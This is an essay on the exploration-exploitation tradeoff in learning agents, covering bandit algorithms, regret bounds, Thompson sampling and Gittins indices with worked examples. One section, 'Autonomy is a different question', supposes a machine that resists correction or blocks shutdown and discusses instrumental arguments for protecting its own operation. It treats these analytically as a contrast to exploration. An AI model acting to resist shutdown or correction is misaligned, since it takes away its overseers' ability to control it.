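# Whether the exploration-exploitation tradeoff is innate to decision making, and how it arises in learning agents

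## What the tradeoff is, and what it would mean for it to be innate

The exploration-exploitation tradeoff is a conflict that an agent can face when it has to learn about its options by choosing among them. An agent here is anything that makes choices, such as a person, an animal, a firm or a computer program. Exploitation means choosing the option with the highest current estimated payoff. Exploration means choosing an option at least partly to learn from the result. For example, a diner exploits by returning to a favourite restaurant and explores by trying the new place across the street to find out whether it is better, at the risk of a worse dinner. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) describes the tradeoff as a balance between staying with the option that gave the highest payoffs in the past and trying options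 that might give higher payoffs in the future.

Researchers in different fields approached the problem differently. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) dates the study of the problem from a paper by William Thompson, of Yale's pathology department. Thompson (1933), in *On the Likelihood that One Unknown Probability Exceeds Another*, saw no objection to using data, "however meagre", to guide an action that must be taken before more data can be collected. He proposed using each of two rival treatments in proportion to the current probability that it is the better one. Thompson (1935), in *On the Theory of Apportionment*, tested this rule, using a cardboard box of ball bearings for randomness. In four runs of 40 trials each, the rule assigned only 5 to 9 trials per run to a treatment that always failed, when its rival failed half the time.

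The modern version comes from the statistician Herbert Robbins. In *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments* (1952), he asked how to sample from two unknown populations to earn as much as possible along the way. A National Academy of Sciences memoir (2024) lists the field that grew out of this work among those he created. In 1960 the control theorist Alexander Feldbaum described "dual control", in which a controller must steer a system and also probe it to learn how it responds. In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991), March applied the terms "exploration" and "exploitation" to organizations, which divide scarce resources between refining what they already do and searching for something new.

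### A problem with two arms

The standard setting is the bandit problem, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". An agent chooses repeatedly among options, called arms, whose average payoffs it does not know, and it sees only the payoff of the arm it chose. Robbins illustrated the problem with two coins of unknown bias, where each head pays a dollar.

Suppose that arm A pays 1 with probability 0.6 and arm B pays 1 with probability 0.5, and that each pays 0 otherwise. Someone who knew these probabilities would always play A and earn 0.6 a round on average, so each play of B loses 0.1 in expectation. Regret is the total expected payoff lost, over all rounds so far, by not always choosing the best option. Robbins used a forerunner of regret, the average loss per toss "due to ignorance of the true state of affairs".

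A greedy agent always exploits and never explores on purpose. Suppose such an agent tries each of two arms once, then always plays the arm with the higher average so far. There are four possible combinations of its first two results.

| First result of A | First result of B | Probability | What the greedy agent does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.3 | Plays A for good, which happens to be right |
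| 0 | 1 | 0.2 | Plays B for good |
| 1 | 1 | 0.3 | Starts from a tie and may settle on either arm |
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | Starts from a tie and stays with the first arm that pays |

The agent goes wrong in the row where A shows 0 and B shows 1, which has probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. It now estimates A at 0 and B at 1. B's average will soon drop towards 0.5, but it can never reach 0, because the early success stays in the record. The agent therefore never plays A again, and never collects the evidence that would correct its estimate of A. Expected regret is at least 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 a round, or 200 over 10,000 rounds, and the two tied rows can only add to it.

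*Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) contains a comparable case, in which the greedy algorithm misses the best arm with probability at least 0.01 and never corrects the mistake, so regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. However, greedy algorithms can do well when there are many arms, as *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms* (2020) found.

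By comparison, an agent that tries each arm 300 times and then commits to the one with the higher average loses 30 in expected payoff from its 300 plays of B. It has about a 0.7 percent chance of committing to the wrong arm, which adds roughly 6 to the expected loss over the remaining 9,400 rounds. Its total expected loss is about 36, far below 200. Some loss is unavoidable for any algorithm that does well across bandit problems of this kind, because its regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds, according to *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014).

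Whether such a long test is worthwhile depends on the horizon, the number of future choices the agent takes into account. With 10,000 rounds ahead, a loss of 30 is small. With 20 rounds ahead, an agent that always picks the wrong arm loses only 2, and a test of any length leaves few rounds in which to make up for the reward it loses.

### What counts as exploring

Behaviour alone does not show whether an agent is exploring, because an agent can keep switching between options without learning which is better. Under one of Robbins's rules, an agent stays with a coin after heads and changes coins after tails. It switches constantly, but it keeps no record beyond the last toss, so it never finds out which coin is better. Robbins calculated that its long-run loss could be as high as 17.2 cents a toss. On arms A and B it would lose about 0.044 a round indefinitely, or some 444 over 10,000 rounds.

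Under his next rule, the agent switches far less and learns far more. The rule reserves two sparse sets of rounds in advance, one for each coin, and on those rounds the agent tosses the assigned coin regardless of past results. On all other rounds it is greedy. If the square-numbered rounds were reserved for A and the rounds just after them for B, 10,000 rounds would include about 100 forced tosses of each coin, and the forced tosses of B would reduce the total reward by about 10. Robbins showed that the average loss per toss goes to zero under any such schedule, provided that the reserved rounds never stop entirely but become a vanishing share of the total.

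Random choice, like switching, is not a reliable sign of exploration. In *Unpacking the Exploration–Exploitation Tradeoff*, a review of work on humans and animals, Mehlhorn, Newell and colleagues (2015) mention female lizards that at first choose mates indiscriminately, which raises their chance of having any offspring. Although the choice is random, its purpose is the immediate payoff, so the reviewers count it as exploitation.

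The same review found that researchers define exploration and exploitation in at least three ways: by the pattern of behaviour (switching or staying), by the value and uncertainty of the chosen option, and by what the agent gets from the choice (information or reward). These differences lead to disputes over how to classify the same kind of behaviour. In one common experiment, participants sample two options freely and then make a single choice that counts. Hills and Hertwig called the sampling phase pure exploration because it yields only information, whereas Gonzalez and Dutt saw a gradual shift towards exploitation within it because participants alternate between the options less over time.

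Whether a behavior counts as exploration also depends on the scale used to describe it. A hummingbird that moves from flower to flower within one meadow is exploring if the unit is the flower, and exploiting if the unit is the meadow. Defining exploration by what the agent stands to learn, rather than by its movements, removes some of this ambiguity, but makes exploration harder to identify, because an observer who sees the agent switch still has to infer why.

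### Where the conflict comes from

Four features of the two-armed problem produce the conflict. First, the agent is uncertain which arm is better. Second, it will choose again, so what it learns now can help it earn more reward later. Third, its observations depend on its choices, and *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) attributes the competition between gathering informative data and earning reward to this dependence. Fourth, trying the arm that looks worse uses up a round the agent could have used on the arm that looks better.

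Remove any one of these and the conflict disappears:

- A shopper who knows both prices for the same article has nothing to find out.
- A traveller who will eat one meal in a town and never come back has no use for what the meal teaches.
- A small investor who owns one of two shares can read both prices in the newspaper, and learns about the other share without buying it.
- Participants who may sample two options without consequence, before the one choice that counts, give up no payoff by looking (though they do spend time).

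At the other extreme are the "observe-or-bet" tasks that Mehlhorn and colleagues describe, in which no single choice provides both information and money. A participant either watches which of two lights comes on and earns nothing, or bets on a light and earns money for a correct guess without seeing the result. Most choices outside the laboratory fall somewhere between. A bird that feeds at a flower, for example, gets nectar and information about the flower on the same visit.

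The four features make a conflict possible but don't guarantee one at every step. When the arm that looks best is also the arm the agent knows least about, choosing it both explores and exploits, and there is nothing to trade off. So not every decision problem contains this conflict. Whether every learner eventually faces it is harder to settle, because few learners of interest make only one choice or get information without giving up reward.

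### Four claims inside one word

Robbins thought his two coins represented, in simplified form, the question of "how we learn—or should learn—from past experience". How agents do learn and how they should learn are different questions, and the word "innate" runs them together. Someone who says that the tradeoff is innate to decision making, or who denies it, may have any of these claims in mind:

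- The conflict is in the problem. Any agent in a situation with the four features faces it, whatever the agent is like.
- Exploring follows from any long-term goal. An agent that wants the most payoff over a long horizon, and reasons well, will explore as a means to that end.
- Organisms inherit a disposition to explore, and would show it without having learned to.
- Agents learn the disposition, through experience or training, and would lack it otherwise.

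The greedy agent on arms A and B shows that a problem can contain the conflict between exploring and exploiting even if the agent has no disposition to explore. A proof that a situation calls for exploration therefore does not show that the creatures or programs in it explore. The disposition can also exist without the conflict. For example, an animal with an inherited taste for novelty might keep sampling alternatives after it had nothing left to learn about them.

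The claim about long-term goals is also weaker than it looks, because it applies only to agents that reason well and care about later rounds. An agent may have a long-term goal but pursue it badly. It may also have a good policy for a horizon of one round, in which case exploring would be a mistake. Even if the claim is true of ideal reasoners, how real agents come to approximate them remains an open question. Natural selection could have built in the habit of exploring, or each individual might have to learn it. Both could also contribute, since an organism may inherit a tendency to explore and then adjust it to the environment it grows up in.

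Learning does not always encourage exploration. March argued that organizations that learn from experience tend to explore less over time, because exploitation brings quicker and more certain returns. They therefore get better at exploiting faster than they get better at exploring, and each gain in competence makes the familiar activity more attractive. He thought this was effective in the short run but potentially self-destructive in the long run. If he is right, some learners explore little because of what experience has taught them.

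A group can apparently get some of the benefits of exploring even if none of its members is disposed to explore. In March's computer model, 50 simulated members of an organization hold beliefs about 30 features of the world. The members gradually adopt the organization's official beliefs, while the official beliefs shift towards those of the better-informed members. When the members conform slowly, the organization usually ends up knowing more, because differences of opinion survive long enough for it to learn from them. March counts this surviving diversity as exploration, although no member chooses anything in order to learn from it.

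We can rarely tell these claims apart by observing behaviour alone. Mehlhorn and colleagues note that it is often unclear whether differences in how much individuals explore come from the individuals or from their surroundings, and even a difference that comes from the individual may be learned. They also conclude that the distinction between exploring and exploiting is often a framework that researchers apply to an agent's behaviour rather than a choice the agent makes. That seems right about many of the hummingbird's movements. It is less convincing about the greedy agent, which loses its 200 whether or not anyone describes the loss as a failure to explore.

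### Autonomy is a different question

In debates about artificial intelligence, autonomy means pursuing goals without being asked and acting to keep the power to do so, including by resisting correction or shutdown. People can easily confuse it with exploration because both suggest an agent that acts on its own initiative.

Exploration and autonomy can each occur without the other. Exploration concerns how an agent chooses among options when it doesn't know their payoffs, while autonomy concerns where its goals come from and whether it will let anyone change or stop it. Thompson's procedure with the box of ball bearings explores, because it keeps giving trials to the treatment that currently looks worse, and the results guide later choices. But its only goal is the one Thompson gave it, and it stops when he puts the box away. A machine could be entirely greedy, always choosing the option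 that currently looks best, and still block every attempt to switch it off.

The arguments about exploration and autonomy have the same form. Information and continued operation are both useful for nearly any long-term goal, so one might expect nearly any capable agent to seek the first and protect the second. Both would then be instrumental goals, meaning goals that an agent pursues because they help it reach some other goal. But the arguments require different premises. The argument about exploration requires an agent that is uncertain, will choose again and learns only from what it tries, all of which are built into the bandit problem. The argument about autonomy requires an agent that has goals beyond its current task, recognizes that people might interfere with them, and has some means of preventing it. The bandit problem includes none of these conditions, so even a proof that every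 intelligent learner must explore would not settle whether intelligence leads to autonomy.

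## The view that every learner faces the tradeoff

Many scientists treat the tradeoff as a feature of the learner's situation, regardless of what kind of learner it is. *Should I stay or should I go?* (Cohen, McClure and Yu, 2007), a review of brain research, describes the same conflict in a fungus that can concentrate its growth in one place or send out threads to sample more distant food, an ant colony inspecting sites for a new nest, and an army choosing between pressing one battle and looking for openings elsewhere. *Explore or reset?* (Algermissen, Bijleveld and colleagues, 2019) states that all organisms face the choice continuously, and *Policy Adjustment in a Dynamic Economic Game* extends the claim to any decision-maker.

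A list of examples can show that the tradeoff is common, but not that every learner faces it. In *The Exploration-Exploitation Dilemma*, Berger-Tal, Nathan and colleagues (2014) tried to derive it from a general model. A subject, which may be an animal, a person or a company, divides its lifetime between gathering knowledge and gathering energy (or money, or prestige). Knowledge makes energy easier to gather, with diminishing returns, but acquiring it uses energy, and it fades over time. They computed the schedule that leaves the subject with the most energy at the end of its life. Whatever parameter values they tried, the schedule drew on the same four phases in the same order. The subject first only explores, living off its reserves. It then gathers just enough energy to survive and spends the rest of its effort on learning. Later it learns only enough to replace what it forgets, and near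 the end it stops learning altogether.

Berger-Tal and colleagues take this as a sign that the dilemma is universal, but much of the result comes from the model's assumptions. The subject starts with no knowledge, cannot gather energy without it, and must spend energy to acquire it. Anything that meets those conditions faces a tradeoff, but the model cannot show that everything meets them. The same paper mentions that an animal with reliable inherited knowledge may not need the first phase, and that the second disappears in a very predictable environment. A better argument for universality would make fewer assumptions and cover every strategy an agent might use, and such an argument exists for the bandit problem.

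### The Lai-Robbins bound

Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, studied algorithms that do well on every problem in some broad family, such as all pairs of arms that give a reward of 1 or 0 with fixed probabilities. Doing well means that the algorithm's regret after T rounds grows more slowly than any positive power of T, even T to the power 0.01. Lai and Robbins proved that every such algorithm keeps playing the worse arms for as long as the game lasts, and that the number of these plays grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of T.

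Take arms A and B again, with their success rates of 0.6 and 0.5. If N(T) is the number of times the algorithm plays B in T rounds, and ln is the natural logarithm, then as T grows without limit

expected N(T) / ln T ≥ 1 / KL(0.5, 0.6).

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how fast observations from one distribution reveal that they do not come from another. For two arms that pay 1 with probabilities p and q, it is

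KL(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

With p = 0.5 and q = 0.6, this gives 0.5 × (−0.1823) + 0.5 × 0.2231, or about 0.0204. Each success on B is evidence that its success rate is 0.6, and each failure is slightly stronger evidence that the rate is 0.5. Since B succeeds and fails equally often, the log odds in favour of the true rate, 0.5, rise by only 0.0204 per play on average. After 100 plays of B, the odds in favour of the true rate are typically about 8 to 1.

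Over 10,000 rounds, ln T is 9.21, and dividing it by 0.0204 gives about 450 plays of B. Each of these plays adds 0.1 to the regret, for a total of about 45. Lai and Robbins considered clinical trials a worthier setting for the problem than slot machines. If the arms were treatments, about 450 of 10,000 patients would get the worse one, and about 45 fewer would recover than if every patient had received the better one.

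The proof shows why a good algorithm can't drop B sooner by comparing the real situation with an imaginary one in which A is unchanged but B's average reward is slightly above 0.6. B is then the better arm, so an algorithm that does well on every problem must play it in nearly all rounds. But the algorithm can only find out which case it is in by playing B, because A behaves identically in both. Suppose it drops B after 100 plays, when the odds favor the real case by about 8 to 1. Equally misleading results would occur fairly often in the imaginary case, and the algorithm would then abandon the better arm and lose a little on every later round. To avoid this, its chance of wrongly dropping B has to shrink roughly as fast as 1/T, so it must wait for odds of about T to 1. The natural log of the odds grows by about 0.0204 per play on average, so reaching odds of 10,000 to 1 takes about 450 plays.

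*Explore First, Exploit Next* (Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz, 2016) reduces this reasoning to one inequality, in which the expected number of plays of B, multiplied by the divergence, limits how differently the algorithm can behave in the two cases. The proof does not depend on how the algorithm works or what it runs on, which is the strongest support for the view that the conflict lies in the problem.

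The bound is asymptotic, however, so it describes long-run growth and does not set a minimum for any particular number of rounds. For 100 rounds, the formula gives 226 plays of B, which is impossible. The table compares the formula with two agents from the earlier example: the greedy agent, which can get stuck on B after one unlucky result, and the agent that tries each arm 300 times and then commits.

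| Rounds | Plays of B in the formula | Cost in the formula | Greedy agent loses at least | Agent that tests 300 times loses about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 338 | 34 | 20 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 451 | 45 | 200 | 36 |
| 100,000 | 564 | 56 | 2,000 | 97 |
| 1,000,000 | 677 | 68 | 20,000 | 700 |

At 10,000 rounds the agent with the fixed test has less regret than the formula gives. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the agent's chance of committing to the wrong arm stays at about 0.7 percent however long the game goes on, so its regret eventually grows in proportion to T. The regret given by the formula rises by only 11 each time the number of rounds is multiplied by ten.

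Even algorithms that satisfy the theorem's conditions can have regret below the formula's value for a long time. Garivier and colleagues ran one of them on six arms with success rates between 0.5 and 5 percent, and its regret stayed under the supposed lower bound except at extremely long horizons. They also proved that regret grows almost linearly at first, while the agent has too little evidence to tell the arms apart and plays them about equally. The logarithmic phase comes last, and they warn that applications may often not reach it.

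Some loss is unavoidable in finite games too. Garivier and colleagues rederive the result that, for any strategy and any number of rounds T, there is a problem with K arms on which the strategy loses at least a twentieth of the square root of KT (or of T itself, if that is smaller). For two arms and 10,000 rounds, this is about 7. Kulkarni and Lugosi (1997) proved that for every rule and every horizon there is a pair of arms on which the rule does hardly better than random guessing. For example, 10,000 rounds are far too few to separate two arms that differ by 0.001, though little is at stake in that case, since guessing would lose only 5.

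### Upper confidence bounds

Algorithms exist that achieve this slow growth. Lai and Robbins built the first, which normally plays the arm with the best average but switches to another if that arm's payoff could still plausibly be as high. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, turned the idea into a much simpler rule called UCB1 (for "upper confidence bound"). The agent plays each arm once. From then on it gives each arm a score,

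average payoff so far + √(2 ln t / s),

where t is the number of rounds played and s is the number of times the agent has played that arm. It plays the arm with the highest score. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as the agent learns about the arm and slowly grows while the agent neglects it.

The rule avoids the trap that the greedy agent falls into. Suppose again that A fails on its first play and B succeeds, and that B then fails once and succeeds once.

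| Results of A | Results of B | Score of A | Score of B | Next play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 + 1.18 = 1.18 | 1 + 1.18 = 2.18 | B |
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0 + 1.48 = 1.48 | 0.5 + 1.05 = 1.55 | B |
| 0 | 1, 0, 1 | 0 + 1.67 = 1.67 | 0.67 + 0.96 = 1.63 | A |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 0.5 + 1.27 = 1.77 | 0.67 + 1.04 = 1.70 | A |

By the fifth round the agent has gone back to A, although A's average is still 0.

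Auer and colleagues proved that in T rounds, UCB1 plays a worse arm at most about 8 ln T / Δ² times, where Δ is the gap between that arm's average payoff and the best. The guarantee holds at every horizon, but it is loose. With a gap of 0.1 and 10,000 rounds, it allows more than 7,300 plays of B, which is worse than choosing at random. In practice, UCB1 does much better. If the observed averages were exactly 0.6 and 0.5, the two arms' scores would be equal after 10,000 rounds if the agent had played B about 880 times, for a loss of about 88. That is twice the Lai-Robbins figure and less than half of what the greedy agent loses.

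Simpler methods can also work if, like Robbins's schedule of reserved rounds, they explore less and less but never stop. An agent that picks an arm at random in a fixed 10 percent of rounds plays B in at least 5 percent of all rounds, so it loses at least 50 over 10,000 rounds and 5,000 over a million. Auer and colleagues showed that regret grows only logarithmically if the share of random choices falls in inverse proportion to the number of rounds played. In their simulations of up to ten arms over 100,000 plays, this method usually beat the others when they tuned it well, but its performance deteriorated quickly when they did not. Its guarantee also requires the agent to know in advance a minimum for the gap between the average payoffs of the best arm and the next best, whereas UCB1 requires only that payoffs lie between 0 and 1.

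### Thompson sampling

Thompson's rule from 1933, now called Thompson sampling, gets the same result in a different way. The agent represents its beliefs about each arm's success rate as a probability distribution. In each round, it draws one random value from each distribution, plays the arm with the highest draw, and updates that arm's distribution with the result. Each arm's chance of being played therefore equals its probability of being the best, as Thompson proposed.

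If the agent starts out regarding all success rates as equally likely, its belief about each arm is a Beta distribution with parameters (successes + 1, failures + 1). After one failure on A and one success on B, the beliefs are Beta(1, 2) for A, with a mean of 1/3, and Beta(2, 1) for B, with a mean of 2/3. If the agent draws 0.21 from its belief about A and 0.74 from its belief about B, it plays B because that draw is higher. A's draw has a 1 in 6 chance of being higher. If B then fails, its belief becomes Beta(2, 2) and the chance of playing A rises to 30 percent. If B succeeds on the play after that, the chance falls to 20 percent. If A's draw is then higher and A succeeds, the chance of playing A again is 37 percent.

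This agent can't get stuck on B either. Even if it played B thousands of times and became certain that B pays 0.5, its belief about A would still be broad, because it rests on a single failure, and a draw from that belief would exceed 0.5 a quarter of the time. The agent also gives up on B only gradually. Once it knows that A pays 0.6, its chance of playing B in a given round is about 2 percent after 100 plays of B with average luck, and a few in 100,000 after 400.

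For almost eighty years, no one knew whether the rule was as good as any other in the long run. Kaufmann, Korda and Munos (2012), in *Thompson Sampling*, settled the question for arms with rewards of 1 or 0. They proved that the regret of Thompson sampling grows no faster than the Lai-Robbins lower bound, including the constant in front of the logarithm. An agent can therefore get its long-run regret down to the minimum that Lai and Robbins derived, using a rule simple enough to carry out with a table of random numbers.

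### What the theorem takes for granted

The argument for universality holds only under the theorem's assumptions, one of which is that the agent has no prior knowledge linking the arms. The proof depended on an imaginary case in which A was unchanged and B was better, and some agents can rule that case out. Bubeck, Perchet and Rigollet (2013) studied an agent that knows the two average payoffs but not which arm has which. If it knows that one arm averages 0.6 and the other 0.5, then once it learns that A is the better arm, it also knows that B is the worse one and has no reason to keep checking. They gave an algorithm for such an agent whose regret never exceeds Δ + 16/Δ, about 160 with a gap of 0.1, however long the game lasts. (The Lai-Robbins formula would take more than 100 trillion rounds to reach 160, so the difference is in how regret grows and not in any practical saving.) They also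 proved that such an agent cannot avoid regret on the order of 1/Δ.

Knowing the maximum possible reward has a similar effect. The theorem places no limit on an agent that has found an arm and knows that no other arm could give a higher reward. Such knowledge is one way an agent can succeed without exploring.

The theorem also assumes that payoffs are stable. Cohen and colleagues point out that real environments change even when nobody acts on them, and that no one has found a generally optimal way to balance exploration and exploitation in changing environments. Slow change probably makes the conflict worse, because old evidence about B goes out of date and the agent has to keep rechecking B at a rate that never fades. Very fast change can remove the conflict, because nothing the agent learned would be useful if the payoffs were shuffled after every round. The model of Berger-Tal and colleagues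 has a milder version of this effect, in which a subject in a highly changeable environment learns continuously as it exploits instead of building up knowledge for later.

The most important assumption is that the algorithm must do well on every problem in the family. An agent that always plays A has no regret on arms of 0.6 and 0.5, and it never explores. It would do badly if the arms were swapped, which is why Lai and Robbins's condition excludes it. But a creature that lives in only one kind of environment never encounters the swapped arms, so an inherited preference for A would serve it well. The theorem applies to agents that don't know which problem they face and must do well on any of them.

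Requiring an agent to perform well only on average over the problems it considers likely, which is the Bayesian standard, rather than on every problem, does not remove the tradeoff in the long run. Lai showed in *Adaptive Treatment Allocation and the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* that rules based on upper confidence bounds are asymptotically optimal by both standards. These rules keep returning to the arms that look worse, and in the long run no policy achieves a better average result over a wide range of problems.

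Given these assumptions, the claim that "any decision-maker" faces the tradeoff is too broad. It holds for agents that are ignorant in a particular way, have many rounds ahead of them, and live in a world stable enough to be worth learning about. That still covers many agents, probably including most of the ants and armies.

### Whether the cost implies two drives

The theorem sets a minimum on how often a good algorithm plays B, whatever leads it to do so. It doesn't support the common description of the tradeoff as a struggle between two urges, one towards reward and one towards knowledge. UCB1 computes one score for each arm and picks the highest, without deciding whether the round is for exploring or exploiting. Thompson sampling makes one random draw for each arm and picks the arm with the highest draw. An observer can label some of these choices as exploration, as one might label the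 agent's return to A in the fifth round, but neither algorithm has a separate part that produces them.

The evidence from human brains is mixed. *Meta-Analysis Reveals That Explore-Exploit Decisions are Dissociable by Activation* pooled imaging studies and found three regions more active when people explored than when they exploited. But the patterns of activity in several regions were more alike than different, and the paper concluded that exploration and exploitation "are not reliable opponent processes".

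Cohen and colleagues claim broadly that the tradeoff is universal, but they also allow for an agent with only one aim. They suggest that when the best strategy for exploring can be worked out, following it "might be thought of simply as higher level exploitation". Such an agent would have no conflict between aims when it played B, but it would still lose 0.1 in expected payoff each time.

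## The view that a perfect planner has one goal, not two

The idea of exploration as "higher level exploitation", which Cohen and colleagues mention in passing, is the standard position in Bayesian decision theory, where "exploration" is a name for choices whose payoff comes later. A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, a probability distribution over what the world might be like, and revises it after each observation. The agent knows how each possible result would change its beliefs, so it can include those changes in its plans. It picks the choice with the highest expected total payoff, counting whatever it will later do with what it learns.

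*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, describes exploration and exploitation as "naturally balanced" in this framework, because the agent values information only for the additional reward it can bring. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that an optimal explorer therefore ignores uncertainty about irrelevant parts of its world.

### Two rounds with an unknown arm

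Suppose an agent has two rounds left and two arms to choose from. One arm always gives a reward of p. The other gives a reward of 1 with an unknown probability and 0 otherwise. The agent considers every probability between 0 and 1 equally likely, so its initial estimate is 0.5. One success would raise the estimate to 2/3, and one failure would lower it to 1/3.

Let p lie between 1/3 and 2/3. If the agent tries the unknown arm first, it expects 0.5 from that round. Half the time it sees a success and plays the arm again, expecting 2/3. The other half it sees a failure and switches to the sure arm, which pays p. The total is

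0.5 + 0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5p,

against 2p for playing the sure arm twice. The first total is larger whenever p is below 5/9, or about 0.556. With only one round left, the agent would choose the unknown arm only if p were below 1/2.

When p is between 0.5 and 0.556, the agent plays the arm that looks worse only because another round follows. If p is 0.52, it gives up 0.02 in expected payoff in the first round. In the second round it expects to gain 0.5 × (2/3 − 0.52), or about 0.073, because half the time it will have found something better than the sure arm. This 0.073 is the value of information, the expected gain in later payoff from what a choice reveals. The agent's net expected gain is about 0.053.

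Information has value here only if it could change the agent's next choice. If p is 0.7, even a success would leave the unknown arm looking worse than the sure one, so a trial is pointless with two rounds left. A trial is also pointless at 0.52 if the other arm already has 50 successes and 50 failures, because one more success would raise its estimate only from 0.5 to about 0.505.

A longer future makes exploring more attractive. The same calculation gives a threshold of 0.591 with three rounds left and 0.616 with four.

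### The Gittins index

With several unknown arms the calculation soon becomes very large. Villar, Bowden and Wason (2015), in *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials*, set it out as a single planning problem, in which the agent's situation at any moment is the record of successes and failures on every arm. For each possible record, the agent gives each arm the value

expected payoff now + d × expected value of the best plan from the updated record,

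and chooses the arm with the highest value. The discount factor d, a number below 1, reduces the weight of a payoff for each round of delay. A factor of 0.9 has the same effect as a 10 percent chance that the game ends after each round, so the agent plans as if it had about 10 rounds to play. By the formula that Villar and colleagues give, working backwards from a cut-off at 100 rounds requires about 1.1 billion calculations for three arms, and more than 400 billion billion for ten.

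Gittins and Jones published a solution to the bandit problem in 1974, and Gittins gave a unified account of the method in 1979. An agent can score each arm separately, using only that arm's record, and always play the arm with the highest score. Weber, in *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem*, repeats the statistician Peter Whittle's story about two well-known colleagues. One asked the other what he would say if told that the problem had a solution, and the other replied that it was "not of such a nature that it can be solved".

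The score, now called the Gittins index, is the sure payoff per round that would leave the agent indifferent between the arm and the sure thing. It is also the best average payoff per round that the agent can get from the arm if it plays at least once and then stops whenever it likes:

index = the maximum, over all stopping rules, of (expected discounted payoff before stopping) / (expected discounted number of rounds before stopping).

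The threshold of 5/9 is the index of an untried arm with two rounds left and no discounting. The best stopping rule is to continue only after a success, which gives an expected payoff of 0.833 over an expected 1.5 rounds, or 5/9 per round. *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015) examines this finite-horizon version of the index.

With no fixed end and a discount factor of 0.9, stopping at the first failure gives a reward of 1.73 over 2.56 discounted rounds, or 0.677 a round. A rule that allows some failures does better, because an arm that fails once after two successes is still worth playing. The best rule gives 0.7029, the value in Weber's table for an untried arm with a uniform prior. With a discount factor of 0.99, that value rises to 0.8699 in the table in Villar and colleagues. An agent that in effect has 100 rounds ahead of it should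 therefore turn down a sure 0.86 a round to try an arm with an expected reward of 0.5.

The index favours arms that have been tried less often. In Weber's table, an arm with one success in three tries has an index of 0.5163, slightly above the 0.5156 of an arm with five successes in eleven, although its estimated success rate is lower (0.40 against 0.46). For normally distributed rewards, the index never falls when the agent's initial uncertainty increases, according to *Some results on the Gittins index for a normal reward process*. This premium for uncertainty results from the planning itself, whereas UCB1 adds a separate bonus.

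An agent that looks only one step ahead can misjudge this premium. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) gives an example in which an agent has already opened a box worth 10 and may open two others for 1 each, but can keep only one prize. The first box holds 14 with probability 1/2 and the second holds 18 with probability 1/5; otherwise they are empty. If the agent could open only one more box, it should take the first, for an expected gain of 1 rather than 0.6. Since it may open both, it should start with the second, for an expected total of 11.4 rather than 11.3. A box's index is the prize in hand at which opening the box would just break even, which is 12 for the first box and 13 for the second. The optimal agent is greedy with respect to this index rather than the next payoff, so it opens the second box first.

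### Why one number per arm is enough

In Weber's explanation, a gambler pays a charge for each play. The charge for an arm starts at its index, which is the most the gambler would pay per round to play at least once and stop when he likes. If bad results push the index below the charge, the charge drops to the new index, just low enough to keep him playing. The charge never rises. On these terms, the gambler's expected payoff cannot exceed the charges he expects to pay, whatever strategy he uses.

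Playing the arm with the highest current charge reaches this limit. The gambler breaks even, because he never leaves an arm while it is worth more than its charge. He also pays the highest charges first, when discounting has reduced them least. No other order of play makes the total charges larger, so none can earn more.

The argument requires the charges on each arm to depend only on that arm's own results, so the arms must be independent, and an arm must not change while the agent plays another. The agent must play one arm at a time and discount geometrically, by the same factor for every round of delay, so that postponing an arm shrinks all its payoffs by the same proportion. If the number of rounds is fixed, postponing an arm instead removes some of its plays, and the rule is no longer optimal in general, though it still works when only one arm is unknown, as in the two-round example.

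When its assumptions hold, the Gittins solution greatly reduces the computation needed. With a cut-off at 100 rounds, the formula in Villar and colleagues gives about 4,900 calculations, however many arms there are. But many ordinary problems violate the assumptions. An employer who hires teams learns about one candidate by watching another with similar qualifications, and two teams may share a member. *Choosing a Good Toolkit II* (2023) gives this as a case where the Gittins solution does not apply.

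### Planning when actions change the situation

In most problems other than bandit problems, an action also affects which choices come next. Suppose a forager is at a patch that yields 0.5 units of food a step. Another patch, two steps away, yields 1 a step with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise, and the forager finds out which when it arrives. With 12 steps left, staying yields 6. Going takes two steps, plus two more to return if the patch is empty, so its expected yield is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 4 = 6.4. With 8 steps left, going yields 3.6 on average and staying yields 4. A forager that plans only two steps ahead never leaves, because over those two steps it would get 1 unit by staying and nothing by travelling.

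The Gittins index can't solve this case, because walking towards one patch takes the forager further from the other. The Bayesian answer is to treat the agent's knowledge as part of its situation. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2012) starts from a Markov decision process, a model in which each action brings a reward and moves the agent, partly by chance, to a new state. It then adds everything the agent has observed so far to the state. In the enlarged problem, called a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, the forager's state is "at the first patch, and 40 percent confident in the second".

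The agent still doesn't know what it will find, but it knows the probability of each finding and how each would change its beliefs. It can therefore solve the enlarged problem like any planning problem with known probabilities, then take the highest-valued action at every step. Guez and colleagues call this acting greedily, and it is the best the agent can do given its beliefs. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls this approach an "elegant solution" to the tradeoff.

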